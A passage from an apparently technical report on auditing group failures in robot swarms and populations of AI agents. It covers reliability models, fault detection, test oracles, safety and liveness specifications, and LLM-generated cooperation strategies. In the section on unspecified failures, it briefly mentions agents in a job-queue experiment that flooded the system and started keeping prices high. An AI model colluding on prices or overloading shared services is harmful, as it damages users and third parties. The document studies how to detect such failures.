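Each robot drives forward and turns away from anything too close. If it goes 2.5 seconds without turning away, it estimates the middle of the group from the other robots' infrared light and heads there. Its beacon sensor detects only whether the beacon's light reaches the robot, so the robot cannot tell where the beacon is. Robots at the front block the beacon's light from reaching those behind them. A lit robot keeps slightly more distance from its neighbours than a shaded one, and this difference makes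 the group drift towards the beacon. In the trials, the drift required at least five robots.

Motor failure was again the dangerous fault. Millard (2016) explains in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that a robot with failed motors keeps emitting infrared light, so the healthy robots include it when they estimate the middle of the group. Whenever they turn back towards the group, they turn partly towards the stuck robot.

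Bjerknes and Winfield measured the time from a failure until the last of the moving robots had got clear of the failed one. They called this the self-repair time. Millard considers the name misleading, because the swarm does not repair the robot but leaves it behind. They ran each case ten times:

| Failure | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, if the failed robot caused no delay | 328 s | 174 s |
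| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 s | Not given |

One dead robot added 59 seconds, well within the normal variation between runs, while one robot with failed motors added 551. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in 4 of 10 runs, so the average of 1,279 seconds understates the damage. In the other 6 runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

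Millard describes a run from the same research in which two healthy robots broke away towards the beacon after another robot's motors failed. They partly shaded the rest of the group, which weakened the contrast between lit and shaded robots that drives its movement. The group was still stuck five minutes after the failure. It escaped only after the two robots in front had drifted to one side, and it left one healthy robot behind.

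An auditor who tested this swarm by switching robots off would have passed it, because it always recovered when two of its ten robots were dead. A useful test also has to include robots that still communicate but cannot do their job. This result does not establish whether software agents fail in the same way.

In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) reproduced the anchoring in simulation. Ten simulated e-pucks reached the beacon after about 600 seconds with no failures, 700 with one and 850 with two. With three failures, they never reached it. In the physical trials, by contrast, two failures were sometimes enough to stop the swarm.

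Timmis and colleagues also let four real e-pucks run their batteries down. The robots' lights kept signalling for 26 to 30 minutes after the wheels had stopped. Winfield and Nembrini had classed a power failure as harmless because it silences the robot, but a battery that runs down gradually causes a partial failure first. An analyst who listed only "working" and "no power" as the robot's possible states would miss this stage.

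A dead robot can do serious harm if the others have no room to go around it. In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (Aina, Bagheri and Goldman, 2025), three robots dug in a tunnel wide enough for two, with a fourth robot switched off and lying across the middle. A robot in this position can jam the whole group. The group recovered much faster when the working robots recorded where they had bumped into others and pushed the stationary robot aside on their way out. The finding that dead robots are harmless therefore depends on the open arenas where it was made.

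### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield next asked how long a swarm would keep working. They began with a standard model for systems that need at least k of their N components. If robots fail independently at a constant rate, a robot is still working after time t with probability e^(−λt), where λ is 1 divided by the mean time before failure. The probability that at least k robots are working is

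P(k, N, t) = Σ C(N, i) · (e^(−λt))ⁱ · (1 − e^(−λt))ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to N.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. Each term is the probability that exactly i robots are working.

Bjerknes and Winfield used a mean time before failure of 8 hours, taken from a two-year record of 13 mobile robots. In a swarm of 10 robots that needs at least five working (N = 10, k = 5), each robot has an 81% chance of still working after 100 minutes, and the swarm has a 99.5% chance of having enough working robots. The swarm's chance falls to 84% after 4 hours and 29% after 8 hours.

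In this model, extra robots help a great deal. A swarm of twenty that still needs only five working robots would have a 91% chance of lasting 8 hours. This usual argument for redundancy assumes that failed robots do not get in the way of the others.

To include that effect, Bjerknes and Winfield worked out how the self-repair time depends on the size of the swarm:

1. Larger swarms move more slowly. Their speed is v = C/√N, where C is a constant.
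2. Larger swarms are also wider. At a fixed density the area grows in proportion to N, so the diameter is d = D√N, where D is another constant.
3. A robot can fail anywhere in the swarm, so on average the others have to move half a diameter to leave it behind.
4. The time required is half the diameter divided by the speed: (D√N/2) ÷ (C/√N) = (D/2C) × N.

A swarm's self-repair time grows in direct proportion to the number of robots. Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape from one with failed motors, or 87.9 seconds per robot. By this estimate, 40 robots would need 3,516 seconds, or nearly an hour.

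More robots can fail while the swarm is trying to escape. Since ten robots always recovered from one motor failure but not from two, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm can recover as long as 90% of its robots work. They set k to 0.9N and t to the self-repair time in the formula above. This gives the following figures:

| Robots | Self-repair time | Expected failures in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Reliability |
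|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 879 s | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,758 s | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 3,516 s | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 8,790 s | 26.3 | 10 | Under 1% |

Doubling the size of the swarm doubles both the number of robots that can fail and the time during which they can fail. The expected number of failures therefore almost quadruples, while the number the swarm can tolerate only doubles. At around 35 robots, expected failures begin to exceed the number the swarm can tolerate, and reliability falls to about 0.5 at 40 robots. As in the retry example, a large group can fail under conditions that a small group recovers from.

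The figure of 40 robots is much less certain than the general trend. It is very sensitive to the 90% rule, which, as Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge, is based on trials with only ten robots. If a swarm could tolerate 20% of its robots failing, the same formula would give 97% reliability at 40 robots, and reliability would fall to 50% somewhere between 70 and 80 robots. The model also assumes that the swarm stays circular as it grows and that every failure is a motor failure, the worst type. The figure of 87.9 seconds comes from ten runs that varied widely.

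Robots that fail less often would also raise the limit. With a mean time before failure of 24 hours, which Millard reports from a later survey of mobile robots, the model gives a reliability of 0.9 at 70 robots instead of 20. Reliability still declines eventually, because the self-repair time continues to grow.

Bjerknes and Winfield argue that one counterexample refutes the claim that swarms are automatically robust and scalable. They expect the same problem in any swarm where failures can occur faster than the group recovers. The problem should be smaller where each robot can do the whole job alone and the others only speed it up. If one robot stops collecting litter, for example, the others need not stop.

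### Finding faulty robots before they stop the swarm

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which robots detect and deal with faulty neighbours. A robot may not notice its own fault or be able to report it, but others can see that it is not moving.

*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) describes a test of a fault-detection system on 20 simulated e-puck robots. Each robot watched its neighbours and described their behaviour with six yes-or-no features, such as whether a neighbour was moving and whether it turned when others were close. A program modelled on the immune system treated common combinations of features as normal and rare ones as suspicious. The robots then voted on which of their neighbours were faulty.

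One robot in each run had one of seven faults. When the whole swarm was doing the same thing, such as flocking or gathering, the robots identified the faulty one 89% of the time on average for five of the faults. They identified it only 55% of the time when its front sensors failed to register obstacles, and 32% of the time when its sensor gave wrong positions for neighbours. In separate runs without faults, the robots accepted healthy neighbours as normal 97% to 99% of the time.

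Some faults went undetected because the robots were not using the broken part. When the swarm was searching for and collecting items, for example, robots rarely needed their position sensors, and the others detected a failed one only 1% of the time. Other faults were missed because the healthy robots compensated for them. A robot that could not sense obstacles fitted into a flock because its neighbours moved out of the way, and they detected the fault only when the robot got stuck against a wall away from the group. A swarm can therefore look healthy to an auditor while it contains a fault that will matter as soon as the task or the surroundings change.

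Millard had robots run internal simulations of their neighbours and compare the results with what the neighbours did. This method does not require most of the swarm to be healthy, but it does require an accurate model of normal behaviour. Tarapore and colleagues instead treated the behaviour of most of the swarm as normal. Their standard can change with the task, but it works poorly when most robots have the same fault.

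Wear and tear affects every robot in a swarm at once. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, points out that earlier studies usually broke a few robots suddenly and left the rest in perfect condition. Gradual wear leaves no clear line between healthy and faulty robots. If worn robots keep operating for too long, the swarm's standard of normal behaviour also gets worse, which makes further faults harder to detect.

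One answer is to service robots before they fail. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) proposed the first system for predicting failures in swarms, so that a robot at risk can still drive to a safe area for maintenance. This keeps the robot from failing where it can anchor the others, and preserves the number of working robots. O'Keeffe developed the detection method further and tested it on up to 20 simulated robots whose motors and sensors wore out at different rates while they collected items. On average, the swarms kept between 70% and 97% of the performance they would have had without wear. In most cases tested, the method also prevented robots from breaking down in the field. These results depend on worn robots having somewhere to go for maintenance, which not every environment provides.

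Faults that come and go need a faster response. A robot may send wrong positions for a few seconds, perhaps because of radio interference, and then work normally again. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, argue that existing methods for swarms are probably too slow to catch such faults. In their system, robots set up backup communication paths in advance and compare information that arrives by different routes. If the two versions differ too much, the robots temporarily switch to the backup. In tests with formations of 20 robots, this kept intermittent faults from disrupting the formation and produced few false alarms. The method makes the swarm less decentralised, because the robots have to maintain a hierarchy under a leader. The tests also assumed that the leader had no faults.

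Detecting a fault does not get the swarm moving again. Timmis and colleagues tried having healthy robots share energy with robots that had run out. After three or four failures, the swarm got closer to the beacon but did not reach it, whether the nearest robot gave energy or three robots shared the task. Some donors had too little energy to share and failed too. Timmis and colleagues therefore proposed a more elaborate method, based on how immune cells surround an infection, in which healthy robots gather around a failed one to contain its influence and recharge it. In their simulations, this allowed the swarm to keep going.

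More extensive sharing has worked in robots made of connected modules. *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience* (Luterbacher, 2026) describes a robot from the Swiss university EPFL that has four triangular modules. Researchers cut off the central module's battery power, sensing and wireless communication. Its neighbours supplied all three, and the robot still walked to a barrier and passed under it. As the researchers added modules, reliability rose if the modules shared all three resources but still fell if they shared only one or two. The robots in a swarm are normally separate, so they would need docking hardware to share power this way.

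## Deciding what counts as a group failure

In Bjerknes and Winfield's trials, ten robots took nearly 15 minutes on average to get clear of one robot with failed motors, though they always succeeded. An auditor could call this a successful recovery or an unacceptable delay, depending on what the swarm is for. The auditor has to decide before the test how long a delay is acceptable, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to accept almost any result.

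### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a test run passes or fails. For a program that adds numbers, the oracle can compare the output with the right answer. A self-organising system, whose parts arrange themselves while it runs, usually has no single right answer. In the naming game, for example, a population can agree on any of ten letters. Two runs from the same starting point may also end differently, so a tester cannot treat the result of an earlier run as the correct one.

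*An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms* (Eberhardinger, Anders and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of power plants that sort themselves into groups, each of which must meet a share of the demand for electricity. The right grouping depends on the weather and on the state of every plant. Even ten plants can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and the tests used up to 1,000 plants, so nobody could list the correct groupings in advance.

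Eberhardinger and colleagues use Donald Rumsfeld's term "known unknowns" for such conditions, because the tester knows that they will occur but not what the correct response will be. Their oracle handles only these, not "unknown unknowns", which are situations the tester is not aware of at all.

An audit can identify group failures by checking for properties that every acceptable outcome must have. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) takes the same approach to single business agents. Its contracts define a class of acceptable outcomes, and an agent passes if it reaches any of them. These can include resolving a request, declining it with a reason or handing it to someone else.

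### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide such properties into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018), the safety property is that the robots never collide or split up, and the liveness property is that they eventually form the desired pattern. Winfield, Sa and colleagues explain in *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* why a specification needs both. Robots that never move satisfy the safety property but never form the pattern, while robots that form the pattern after several collisions satisfy only the liveness property.

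It is easy to write a group property that holds even when the group has failed. Winfield and colleagues studied robots that try to stay together using short-range radio. One property they wanted was that every robot would eventually stay in contact with at least k others. But if k is 4, ten robots can split into two groups of five that drift apart forever, and every robot still has four contacts. This happens because the property covers only each robot's neighbourhood, not the connection of the whole swarm. To rule out such splits, the auditor can require that a message be able to travel from any robot to any other, through as many robots as necessary.

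Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested a similar property by model checking, which uses a program to examine every possible sequence of events in a simplified model. The robots moved on a small grid whose edges wrapped around, and each robot turned back when it had no neighbour in range. The property was that no robot would ever lose contact permanently. Two robots that moved at the same time always satisfied it, but three did not. In one failing run, two robots travelled north together while the third went south. The third lost contact after one step, then turned round and followed the others at the same speed, so it never caught up. The other two kept going because each still had a neighbour. With four robots, this property would have the same loophole, because two separate pairs would satisfy it.

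The result also depended on timing. When the model allowed the two robots to move one at a time, they too could lose each other permanently. Dixon and colleagues judged simultaneous movement more realistic for their robots, which check for neighbours several times during each move. Software agents may wait much longer between checks, so an auditor should not assume that they react simultaneously.

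According to the 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, field tests and simulations cover only particular instances of a swarm's behaviour. Model checking covers all of them, but only for a small model, because three robots on an eight-by-eight grid already have about 134 million possible states. The survey also describes work by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who used a related method to find the proportion of faulty robots at which a swarm stops satisfying a property.

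For larger populations, auditors have to rely on test runs, which can never disprove a pure liveness property. If the swarm has not reformed after an hour, it might still do so in the next minute. The auditor therefore has to add a deadline, as in the earlier requirement that failed requests return to zero within ten minutes.

### The corridor of correct behaviour

A population that recovers from disturbances will sometimes be in an unacceptable state, so a rule that fails it on every such occasion is too strict. Eberhardinger, Seebach and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Testing Self-organizing, Adaptive Systems*, deal with this by using the "corridor of correct behaviour", an idea from earlier work by Güdemann and colleagues. For the power plants, it works as follows:

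1. The tester writes constraints that describe acceptable states. Every plant must belong to exactly one group, for example, and the groups must be able to forecast their output about equally well.
2. The system is inside the corridor as long as it meets all the constraints.
3. A disturbance, such as a change in the weather, may push it out. In ordinary software, a broken constraint is a failure. Here it is the situation that self-organisation exists to handle, so it does not yet count as one.
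4. The system has to detect the problem, compute an acceptable arrangement and distribute it to the plants.
5. If the system returns to the corridor, it passes. If it could have returned but did not, it fails.

Eberhardinger (2018), in *Model-Based Testing for Self-Organization Mechanisms*, classifies failures by whether detecting, computing or distributing went wrong in step 4. He also explains why step 5 requires a return to have been possible. In a factory where robots share out drilling and other jobs, if one robot's drill breaks, another robot can take over its drilling. If every drill breaks, no arrangement will work, so the self-organising mechanism is not to blame. The owner loses production whether the mechanism fails or no arrangement could work, so an auditor of the whole system should record both cases, but separately.

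Eberhardinger rejects the simplification of excusing any system that shuts itself down after leaving the corridor, because a system that did so every time would count as correct but be useless. A specification for software agents should likewise require some useful work. Otherwise, agents that stop sending requests will pass every overload test.

Once the constraints are written down, a program can check for failures. After each step of a test, it takes a snapshot of the system and evaluates every constraint. Eberhardinger and colleagues kept all the simulated plants synchronized so that the snapshot would be consistent. They acknowledge that this misses failures that occur only when agents are at different stages of their work, as they normally are in a loosely coupled network.

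### When one mechanism hides another's error

Error masking occurs when a system ends up in an acceptable state even though part of it has malfunctioned. Suppose two power plants belong to the same group and the grouping algorithm leaves both out of its new plan. Since neither gets an instruction to move, they stay together in their old group, and the final arrangement can meet every constraint even though the plan was wrong. In other cases a second mechanism compensates for the error, perhaps very inefficiently. It also happens in robot swarms, as when healthy robots moved out of the way of one that could not sense obstacles.

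Eberhardinger and colleagues therefore test the self-organising part in isolation, replacing everything around it, including other self-organising mechanisms, with a simulated environment. The oracle checks the algorithm's plan before the plants carry it out, then checks the resulting arrangement.

To evaluate the method, they planted nine faults in two grouping algorithms, one fault at a time, and tested one of the faults in a second setting as well. They ran 700 test sequences for each of these ten cases, which made 7,000 sequences and 3,679,326 individual test cases. A week of testing before they planted any faults had found no failures. The results for six of the ten cases show how much masking can vary:

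| Planted fault | Times the fault corrupted the algorithm's work | Detected in the plan | Detected in the final arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging two groups leaves an old group in place | 130 | 82% | 80% |
| Merging two groups loses a plant | 1,603 | 2% | 2% |
| Exchanging plants between groups duplicates one | 16 | 50% | 31% |
| The same fault, with the number of groups fixed | 376 | 59% | 51% |
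| The algorithm overlooks a group when there are more than 100 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Groups of more than 100 lose plants | 58,443 | 0.2% | 0% |

The oracle detected every fault at least once. Checking only the final arrangement would have missed all four faults in one of the algorithms, including the last two in the table. Even checking the plan missed many errors, because an algorithm may discard a faulty arrangement when it finds a better one. Depending on the fault, 70% to 98% of the sequences revealed no failure. Fixing the number of groups exposed the fault in exchanging plants far more often, because the algorithm could no longer split or merge groups and had to exchange plants instead.

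All the injected faults made plants go missing or appear twice, which the constraints directly forbid. The evaluation therefore measures how well the method finds violations of a good specification, but not whether a tester would have written one. Testing agents in isolation also has a drawback for a collective audit, since it removes the interactions that can cause a group failure. Eberhardinger and colleagues propose testing single agents first, then groups, then the whole system, which would let an auditor look for masked errors and still test the group.

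### From hazards to limits: the AERoS cloakroom

Somebody has to derive the corridor's constraints from what could go wrong. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for deriving such constraints for robot swarms, adapted from guidance on the safety of machine learning. Its six stages are to define the scope, set safety requirements, decide what data and tests are needed, design the group behaviour, verify it and deploy it.

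Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests. One hazard is that robots block an important path. The designers look for something measurable that indicates this hazard, such as the number of robots standing still, and then set a limit that is realistic for the equipment. Three of the resulting requirements are:

- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site at any time, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than 10 seconds.
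- The number of stationary robots may rise by less than 10% when half of the swarm has motor faults affecting half of the wheels.
- During 1,000 seconds without faults, the robots may come within 2 metres of a person fewer than 10 times in total.

The last requirement shows why some limits have to apply to the group. If ten robots each pass close to a guest once, the swarm breaks the limit even though no robot has done anything unusual. Other requirements apply to each robot, such as staying below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. The requirement about motor faults covers the kind of partial failure that stalled the beacon swarm.

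Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review the requirements and checked nearly all of them in a simulation of a 4-by-4-metre laboratory. This is a much smaller setting than an event with thousands of guests, and they say the process still needs a complete worked example and more applications. The thresholds are best read as examples of how to write a limit.

### Choosing a group-level variable

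A group-level variable is a number computed from the whole population, such as the share of robots standing still. It has to track the harm closely, which an obvious choice may not do. In the beacon swarm, the healthy robots kept moving but stayed stuck around the one with failed motors. The count of stationary robots would have been one, but the distance from the swarm's centre to the beacon would have shown that the whole group had stopped making progress.

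Some variables even improve during a failure. In the retry example with 56 agents, the server handles about twice as many requests a minute during the permanent overload as in normal operation, so an auditor who measured requests handled would conclude that the system had become healthier. Measuring the share of requests that fail avoids this error.

In *How Swarms Differ*, Jesus and Kuckling (2026) tested how well four existing sets of variables distinguish one group behaviour from another. Each set was designed for a particular purpose, such as recognising flocking. Jesus and Kuckling simulated six behaviours: two kinds of flocking, two kinds of random walk, gathering and spreading out. They ran each behaviour 50 times in each of three settings, with 30 or 40 agents, and compared the results using four measures of similarity.

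One set had eight variables, including the swarm's radius and local density. On a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, gathering and spreading out scored 0.86 with this set, even though they are opposites, while the two kinds of flocking scored 0.83. A measure designed for swarms clearly separated flocking from gathering using the same eight variables. But with another set, that measure also gave the two opposites a higher similarity than the two kinds of flocking. A set of variables can therefore be judged only together with the measure used to compare it.

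Jesus and Kuckling also trained a classifier to name the behaviour from each set of variables. It was right between 35% and 49% of the time on new examples, compared with 17% for guessing. Each example lasted only half a second, which may have made the task harder, and they tried only one type of classifier. Still, a set of variables that worked in one study may fail on a different behaviour. An auditor can check a variable beforehand by testing whether it separates populations already known to be healthy from those known to be failing.

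### A sample specification for software agents

Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, so a specification for them also needs a tolerated failure rate. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, provide a useful template for single agents. It distinguishes hard constraints, which the agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break briefly. Three numbers set the standard:

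- p is the required probability of success.
- δ is the tolerated deviation, so the agent should normally meet at least a share 1 − δ of its soft constraints.
- k is the number of steps it has to recover when it falls below that share.

The agent meets the standard if two conditions each hold with probability at least p: it breaks no hard constraint during a session, and it recovers from every excessive deviation within k steps. This standard adds a recovery deadline and an allowed failure rate to the corridor.

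The same template can be applied to a population. The following specification uses the server from the retry example:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Population | 50 agents with the same model and instructions, sharing a server that handles 1,000 requests a minute |
| Disturbance | One outage of one minute, at a random time in the first half of a one-hour run |
| Variable | The share of requests that fail in each minute, taken from the server's log |
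| Bound | At most 1%, except during the outage and the recovery time |
| Recovery time | Within 10 minutes of the server's return, the share is back to 1% or less, and it stays there |
| Useful work | The agents finish at least 90% of their assigned tasks by the end of the run |
| Tolerated failure rate | Fewer than 5% of runs break any of these requirements |

Under the fixed retry rule, these agents would meet the recovery requirement after a one-minute outage, but the earlier calculation showed that they would not meet it after a two-minute one. The specification should therefore state the disturbance as well as the bound.

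*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) proposes rules for contracts with single agents that are also useful here. The agent does not write the condition it has to meet, and a failed measurement never counts as a pass. Recovery after the deadline is recorded but does not cancel the failure, so a population that needs 12 minutes has failed this specification even if it then runs perfectly. The auditor may also want to record how close each run came to failing, which helps in searching for triggers.

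To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs fail, the auditor needs 59 independent runs without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one run fails, the number rises to 93. Each run has to include the whole population, because multiplying the failure rates of single agents can be badly misleading. Bhardwaj and colleagues had pairs of agents built on the same model work on thousands of tasks, with one handing over to the other. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time. If two such agents each fail on 10% of tasks, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of 1%, but with that much overlap both actually fail on over 9%.

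### Failures that nobody thought to specify

A specification that limits outcomes can reveal failures whose causes nobody foresaw, but someone has to think of which outcomes to limit. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, an auditor would not have had to predict how the agents would flood the system, because any reasonable limit on rejected requests would have exposed the problem. But that limit would never reveal that agents had started to keep prices high, unless someone had thought to include prices in the specification too.

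A second specification, written independently, can help catch misread requirements. *Back-to-Back Testing of Self-organization Mechanisms* (Eberhardinger, Habermaier and colleagues, 2016) compares a self-organising factory cell with a separately developed model of what the cell was supposed to do. The comparison revealed six real faults, mostly misreadings of the requirements. In one case, the mechanism treated two-way routes between robots as one-way and overlooked workable arrangements. Five faults appeared within 15 test cases, while the sixth took 1,609 test cases and seven minutes. The method assumes that two developers will not misread a requirement in the same way, and it cannot supply a requirement that neither had.

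Another approach is to look for anything unusual. Novelty search, a technique from evolutionary computing, favours behaviours that differ from those already seen, so an auditor can use it to collect varied examples for people to inspect. One way to measure the difference, tested by Jesus and Kuckling, sorts each variable into low, medium and high and counts how often agents are in each combination. The score ranges from 0 for two runs with the same counts to 1 for two with no combinations in common. The auditor doesn't have to define failure in advance but still has to choose the variables, and a poor choice may make a swarm that scatters look much like one that gathers.

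The auditor can also compare the population with a baseline population that behaved acceptably. Bhardwaj and colleagues do this for single agents with a drift score. By default, 60% of the score reflects broken constraints and 40% reflects how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from that of a reference session, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 50 agents sharing a server, this comparison would show a large change in the first minute after the outage, when two-thirds of all requests are replacements for failed ones, compared with none in normal running. This gives a distance of 0.46. The auditor would notice the change even without having thought about retries.

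Comparison with a baseline can also mislead. If the reference population was already keeping prices high, high prices will look normal. Comparing the mix of actions misses changes in timing, because 50 agents that begin to send all their requests in the same second still send the same number of each kind per minute. A large difference may also be harmless, for instance after the owner gives the agents a new task.

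An auditor can use novelty and distance from a baseline to find behaviour worth examining, but not to decide whether a run passes. A person has to judge whether the behaviour does any harm. If it does, the auditor can write a new constraint, but should test it on fresh runs. The run that prompted the constraint is certain to break it, so counting that run would exaggerate how often the population fails.

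## Choosing how many agents to test and in what mixture

A population that meets its specification with 50 agents may break it with 60, or with 50 if a few of them run a different model. Size and composition are therefore test inputs, like the length of an outage. A group can be too large or too small. The retry overload began at 56 agents, while the beacon swarm needed at least five robots to move as a group.

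Adding agents to a group can also change how often each pair meets and what share of the group each type makes up. If every agent has 20 encounters with random partners, each pair meets five times on average in a group of 5 but less than once in a group of 50. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) points out this problem in earlier experiments on groups of language-model agents. It also cites a finding that the share of adversaries in a group, rather than their number, predicts whether agents defect during deliberation. An auditor who keeps three adversaries and doubles the number of ordinary agents cuts that share almost in half, so any improvement may be due mainly to the lower share rather than the larger group. Varying the size with the shares fixed, and then the shares with the size fixed, helps separate the two effects.

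### Groups of up to 256 strategies

Willis and colleagues varied both the number of agents and their mixture. They had in mind many AI assistants that share a limited online service, each working for a different user and unable to negotiate with the others. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. Half of the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". They generated 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. The programs then played the games without further calls to the models, which made large groups practical to test. Developers can also read such programs before releasing them.

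Each game lasts 20 rounds. Players choose between cooperating and defecting, and see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

| Game | Cooperate | Defect | What the group gets | Best result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute 1 unit | Keep it | Contributions double and everyone gets an equal share | Everyone contributes |
| Collective risk | Contribute 1 unit | Keep it | Everyone gets 2 units if at least half contribute | Exactly half contribute |
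| Common pool | Take a little of a shared stock | Take twice as much | What remains can regrow | Everyone holds back until the last round, then takes the rest |

In the public goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1 unit and gets back 2/n, where n is the group size. The return is 0.5 units in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players in larger groups therefore have a stronger reason to defect, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this incentive from the effect of group size itself.

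The common pool game has the same tipping point for any group size. The stock dies out over time unless more than two-thirds of the players hold back. If f is the share who hold back, each round's harvest leaves f/2 of the stock. When the stock is small, what remains then roughly triples, so the stock multiplies by about 1.5f each round, which is above 1 only when f is above two-thirds. If three-quarters of the players always hold back, the stock settles at 44% of its maximum.

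In the first of three analyses, behavioural fingerprinting, Willis and colleagues recorded how each program responded to all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' choices in a four-player game of seven rounds. Gemini's Collective strategies were the least cooperative in all three games. In the public goods game, they cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. Gemini's tended to contribute only if all three other players had just done so, whereas Claude's and GPT's usually contributed if at least one had.

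The wording of the prompt also mattered. In the common pool game, strategies written for the word "collective" were more like the Selfish strategies than like those written for the other three Collective words. This happened with all three models, so users who want the same behaviour but word their prompts differently can create different populations.

The second analysis, self-play, measured how well groups did when all their strategies came from one model. Willis and colleagues drew groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 in every mixture of Collective and Selfish strategies, 200 times per mixture. They scored total reward on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest possible).

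In the public goods game, groups of Claude and GPT strategies collapsed when the Collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish, because its Selfish strategies were much more likely to cooperate in the first round. In the collective risk game, groups did best when about half of the strategies were Collective, since further contributions were wasted. An auditor who tested only all-Collective and all-Selfish groups would have missed both the collapse point and the best mixture.

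The common pool game showed most clearly that results from small groups can mislead. In groups of 4, Gemini's strategies did well in every mixture, and an auditor who compared the models at that size would have ranked Gemini first. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only 50% even when all of them were Collective, while all-Collective groups from the other two models did well at every size.

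### When users copy one another

The third analysis let the mixture change over time. It simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, the users' programs played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with one other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(other's score − own score))).

Scores ran from 0 to 1 and β, the strength of selection, was 1. A user therefore copied an equally successful user half of the time and a more successful one somewhat more often. Occasional random changes kept every option available. Willis and colleagues ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the last 100 generations:

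| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% score in the collective risk game is no better than the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody ever contributes. The lowest possible score goes instead to a group that falls one contribution short, because its members' contributions achieve nothing.

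Small groups probably protect cooperation because some of them contain only Collective users by chance. If half of all users are Collective, this happens in one in 16 random groups of 4, and the members of such a group can earn enough for others to copy them. An all-Collective group of 64 would practically never occur. Small and large groups still differed in this way when Willis and colleagues had each user play 16 games per generation instead of 4, and when they made selection four times weaker or stronger.

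Welfare was sometimes high even when few users were Collective. With stronger selection, welfare in the common pool game with groups of 4 reached 94%, though only 12% of users were Collective. Selfish Gemini users made up 87%, and their strategies work well in small groups.

The games leave out much of what real agents can do. Players have only two actions, cannot communicate, and are anonymous, so they cannot build reputations. Communication could well change the results, since conversation reduced overuse in the fishing simulation. Each program can react to earlier rounds, but its rules stay fixed, whereas a language model consulted every round might reconsider. The simulated users have no brand loyalty or switching costs. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk rather than forecasts.

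Besides average welfare, an auditor would want to record how many draws fall below a stated limit, because a mixture that averages 90% could still fail badly in one draw out of ten.

### Proofs for every group size

Tests at 4, 16, 64 and 256 leave all the other sizes untested. For simple robots, a mathematical proof can cover them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, call a number t an emergence threshold for a property if every swarm of t or more robots has that property. Their method works as follows:

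1. The analyst describes one robot completely, including every state it can be in, what it may do in each state and how it reacts to nearby robots. All the robots follow this description and move at the same time on a finite grid.
2. A simplified model stands in for swarms of every size. It tracks individually only the few robots that the property mentions. For the rest, it records which states are occupied, without counting the robots in each. This keeps the model finite however large the swarm gets.
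3. The procedure lists every course of events in this model and cuts off loops after a few repetitions. More complicated properties require more repetitions.
4. It then counts how many robots are enough to produce everything on the list. This number is t.
5. An ordinary model checker tests the property on a swarm of exactly t robots. Beyond t, extra robots add nothing that could change the answer, so a pass or a failure at t applies to every larger swarm too.

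The result need not be the smallest possible threshold, and it does not cover swarms below t.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio illustrate this with robots that try to gather on a 5-by-5 grid whose edges wrap around. A robot turns back when it loses a neighbour that fewer than β of its other neighbours can still detect. If its number of neighbours grows, it makes a random quarter turn. The property to check is that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. The calculation gives t = 16, and the property fails for a swarm of that size, so gathering is not guaranteed in any swarm of 16 or more.

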